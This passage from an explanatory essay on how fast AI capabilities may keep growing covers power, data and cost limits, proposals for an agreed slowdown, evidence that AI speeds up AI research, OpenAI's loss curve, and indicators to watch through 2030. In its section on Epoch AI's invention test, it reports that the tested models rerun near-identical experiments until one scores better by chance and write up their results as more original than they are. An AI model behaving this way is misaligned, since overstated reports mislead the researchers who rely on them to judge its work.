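Electric power is the first limit that AI training would reach, but the estimate of that limit is very uncertain, ranging from 1,000 to 100,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4. If training runs keep growing at the past rate, they would reach the low end of that range by about 2028. The Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the largest single run would need 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030, the output of 4 to 16 large nuclear reactors. Companies can build gas turbines or split a run between sites, so a power shortage would probably raise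 costs and cause delays before it stopped any of them.

Human-written training text may run out sooner than the table suggests. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues (2024) expected companies to use up the public stock between 2026 and 2032. Models can now generate much of their own training material in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check it, but this is harder for work that needs human judgement.

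The capital estimate extends the cost trend from Cottier and colleagues, which would bring the cost of one training run to $1 trillion by about 2035. Money would probably become a constraint before then, because companies also pay for experiments and for serving customers. This limit is economic rather than physical, as it was for speed, which stopped rising because the next increase wasn't worth its cost.

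An agreed slowdown could come before any of these. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve AI capabilities more slowly, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then proposed common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, that a company would not cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

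In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as a limit because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. For example, a limit on loss would have treated GPT-4o and o3 as nearly equal. Politicians and executives will decide whether a slowdown happens, so a trend line is little help in predicting it.

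### AI systems that help to build their successors

The strongest reason to think that the history of travel speed is a poor guide to AI is that a better AI model can help researchers train its successor, while a faster rocket does not help engineers design the next one.

Whether AI's help with research compounds depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose that doubling the efficiency of AI software also doubles the pace of research, but that each doubling takes k times as much research as the last. If the first doubling takes 12 months and k is 1.5, the next ones take 9 months, then about 7, then 5. The total time never exceeds 48 months, however many doublings there are, so growth is hyperbolic. If k is 3, the next doublings take 18 months and then 27, so progress slows despite AI's help. Stine's speed curve was also hyperbolic, but he had no mechanism to explain it. AI forecasters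 do have a mechanism, which is that AI speeds up AI research, but they don't have a reliable value for k.

Past data could make k look too low. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some methods help little in small training runs but a great deal in large ones. If so, some of the gains researchers credit to better methods also depended on larger budgets, and AI systems working with a fixed budget could not repeat them. Davidson expects the effect to be small because he guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, when budgets have barely changed. He asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

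### Evidence that research is speeding up

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February (reported in Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic's own models did the rating, and people supervised the work. The share also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and people did the rest no faster than before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

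Claude also speeds up the work that people lead, so the true gain could be larger. Starting from Anthropic's report that its staff complete eight times as much code a day as before AI, Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that coding agents alone have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. However, METR found in March 2026 that about half of the code changes that passed a popular benchmark's tests were not good enough for the projects' maintainers to accept.

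METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mowshowitz, METR attributed most of the increase to AI and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But METR also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew the published graph and found that one jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate fitted it quite well.

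In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. She calculates by simple extrapolation that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, but a single doubling in pace cannot show whether it will.

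### The sudden fall in OpenAI's loss

New evidence on AI progress comes from OpenAI's record of how well its models predict a fixed sample of its own code. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (a typical probability of 37 per cent for the correct token) and 0.91 for GPT-4 (40 per cent). A model at about 0.76 (47 per cent) began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 (about 50 per cent).

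Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the loss figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. If computation kept growing at a steady rate, a power law would predict slightly smaller falls each year, so something else must have changed.

AI research assistants are one possible cause of the faster fall in loss. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests a simpler one, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. On this account, OpenAI applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, using computing power it had built up in the meantime. The longer record gives this some support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss barely changed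 between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If the 0.76 model dates from about September 2026, the loss fell by an average of about 0.043 a year after GPT-4, which is twice the earlier rate rather than seven times.

OpenAI did not publish the training computation behind each model, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from using more of it. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the shape of the graph may be an artefact of the measurement. The two main explanations, a backlog of old research and help from AI, should become easier to tell apart during 2027, because the backlog will run out while help from AI should grow.

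### What AI researchers still can't do

Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report that it gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of graphics chip time and asked them to beat a strong existing method. It compared their results with a recent human invention, unknown to either model, in which an AI system teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

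Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 per cent after adjusting for how slow its method was. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5 found nothing useful. Both models repeated almost identical runs until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups made the results look more original than they were. Two newer models probably had the human paper in their training data and still failed to match its result, so both finding a good idea and carrying it out were difficult.

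One invention is a small sample, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have. But *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, based on two case studies, supports a similar conclusion. Agents make progress on research tasks when the results are easy to check, and do worse when they have to decide what is worth trying and whether it worked.

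Research could still double in pace despite these failures. Researchers spend much of their time writing code and running experiments, which AI does well, so they can work much faster even if it can't replace them. Factory owners in the 1890s also gained something from electric motors before they redesigned their buildings. For progress to compound, AI would also have to choose and check the research, because otherwise the people doing that work would limit its speed.

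### Signs to watch

The table lists results that would favour one side or the other; results between the two columns would be weak evidence for either. OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months if the 2026 slope continued, but would take almost three years at the earlier slope. METR's 27-hour time horizon would reach about 350 hours by the end of 2027 at the recent doubling rate and about 100 hours at the old one. Anthropic's revenue would need to grow 2.4-fold in a year to match the past growth in training costs.

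| Measure | Continuation | Flattening |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of OpenAI's best model on the same code | 0.70 or lower by June 2027 | Still above 0.70 at the end of 2027 |
| METR's time horizon at the end of 2027 | 350 hours or more | Under 50 hours |
| Epoch AI's invention test by the end of 2027 | A model matches a human method it has never seen | The best model achieves less than half the gain |
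| Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2027 | $41 billion or more | Under $25 billion |
| Power used by the largest training run by the end of 2030 | 4 gigawatts or more | Under 2 gigawatts |

An agreed slowdown could produce several of the results in the last column without any technical limit, so a forecaster would need to check for such an agreement before concluding that AI had reached a limit. A fall in investment may be the earliest sign of a slowdown. Reactor orders collapsed in the mid-1970s, but nuclear capacity kept growing for years afterwards as builders finished the plants already under way.
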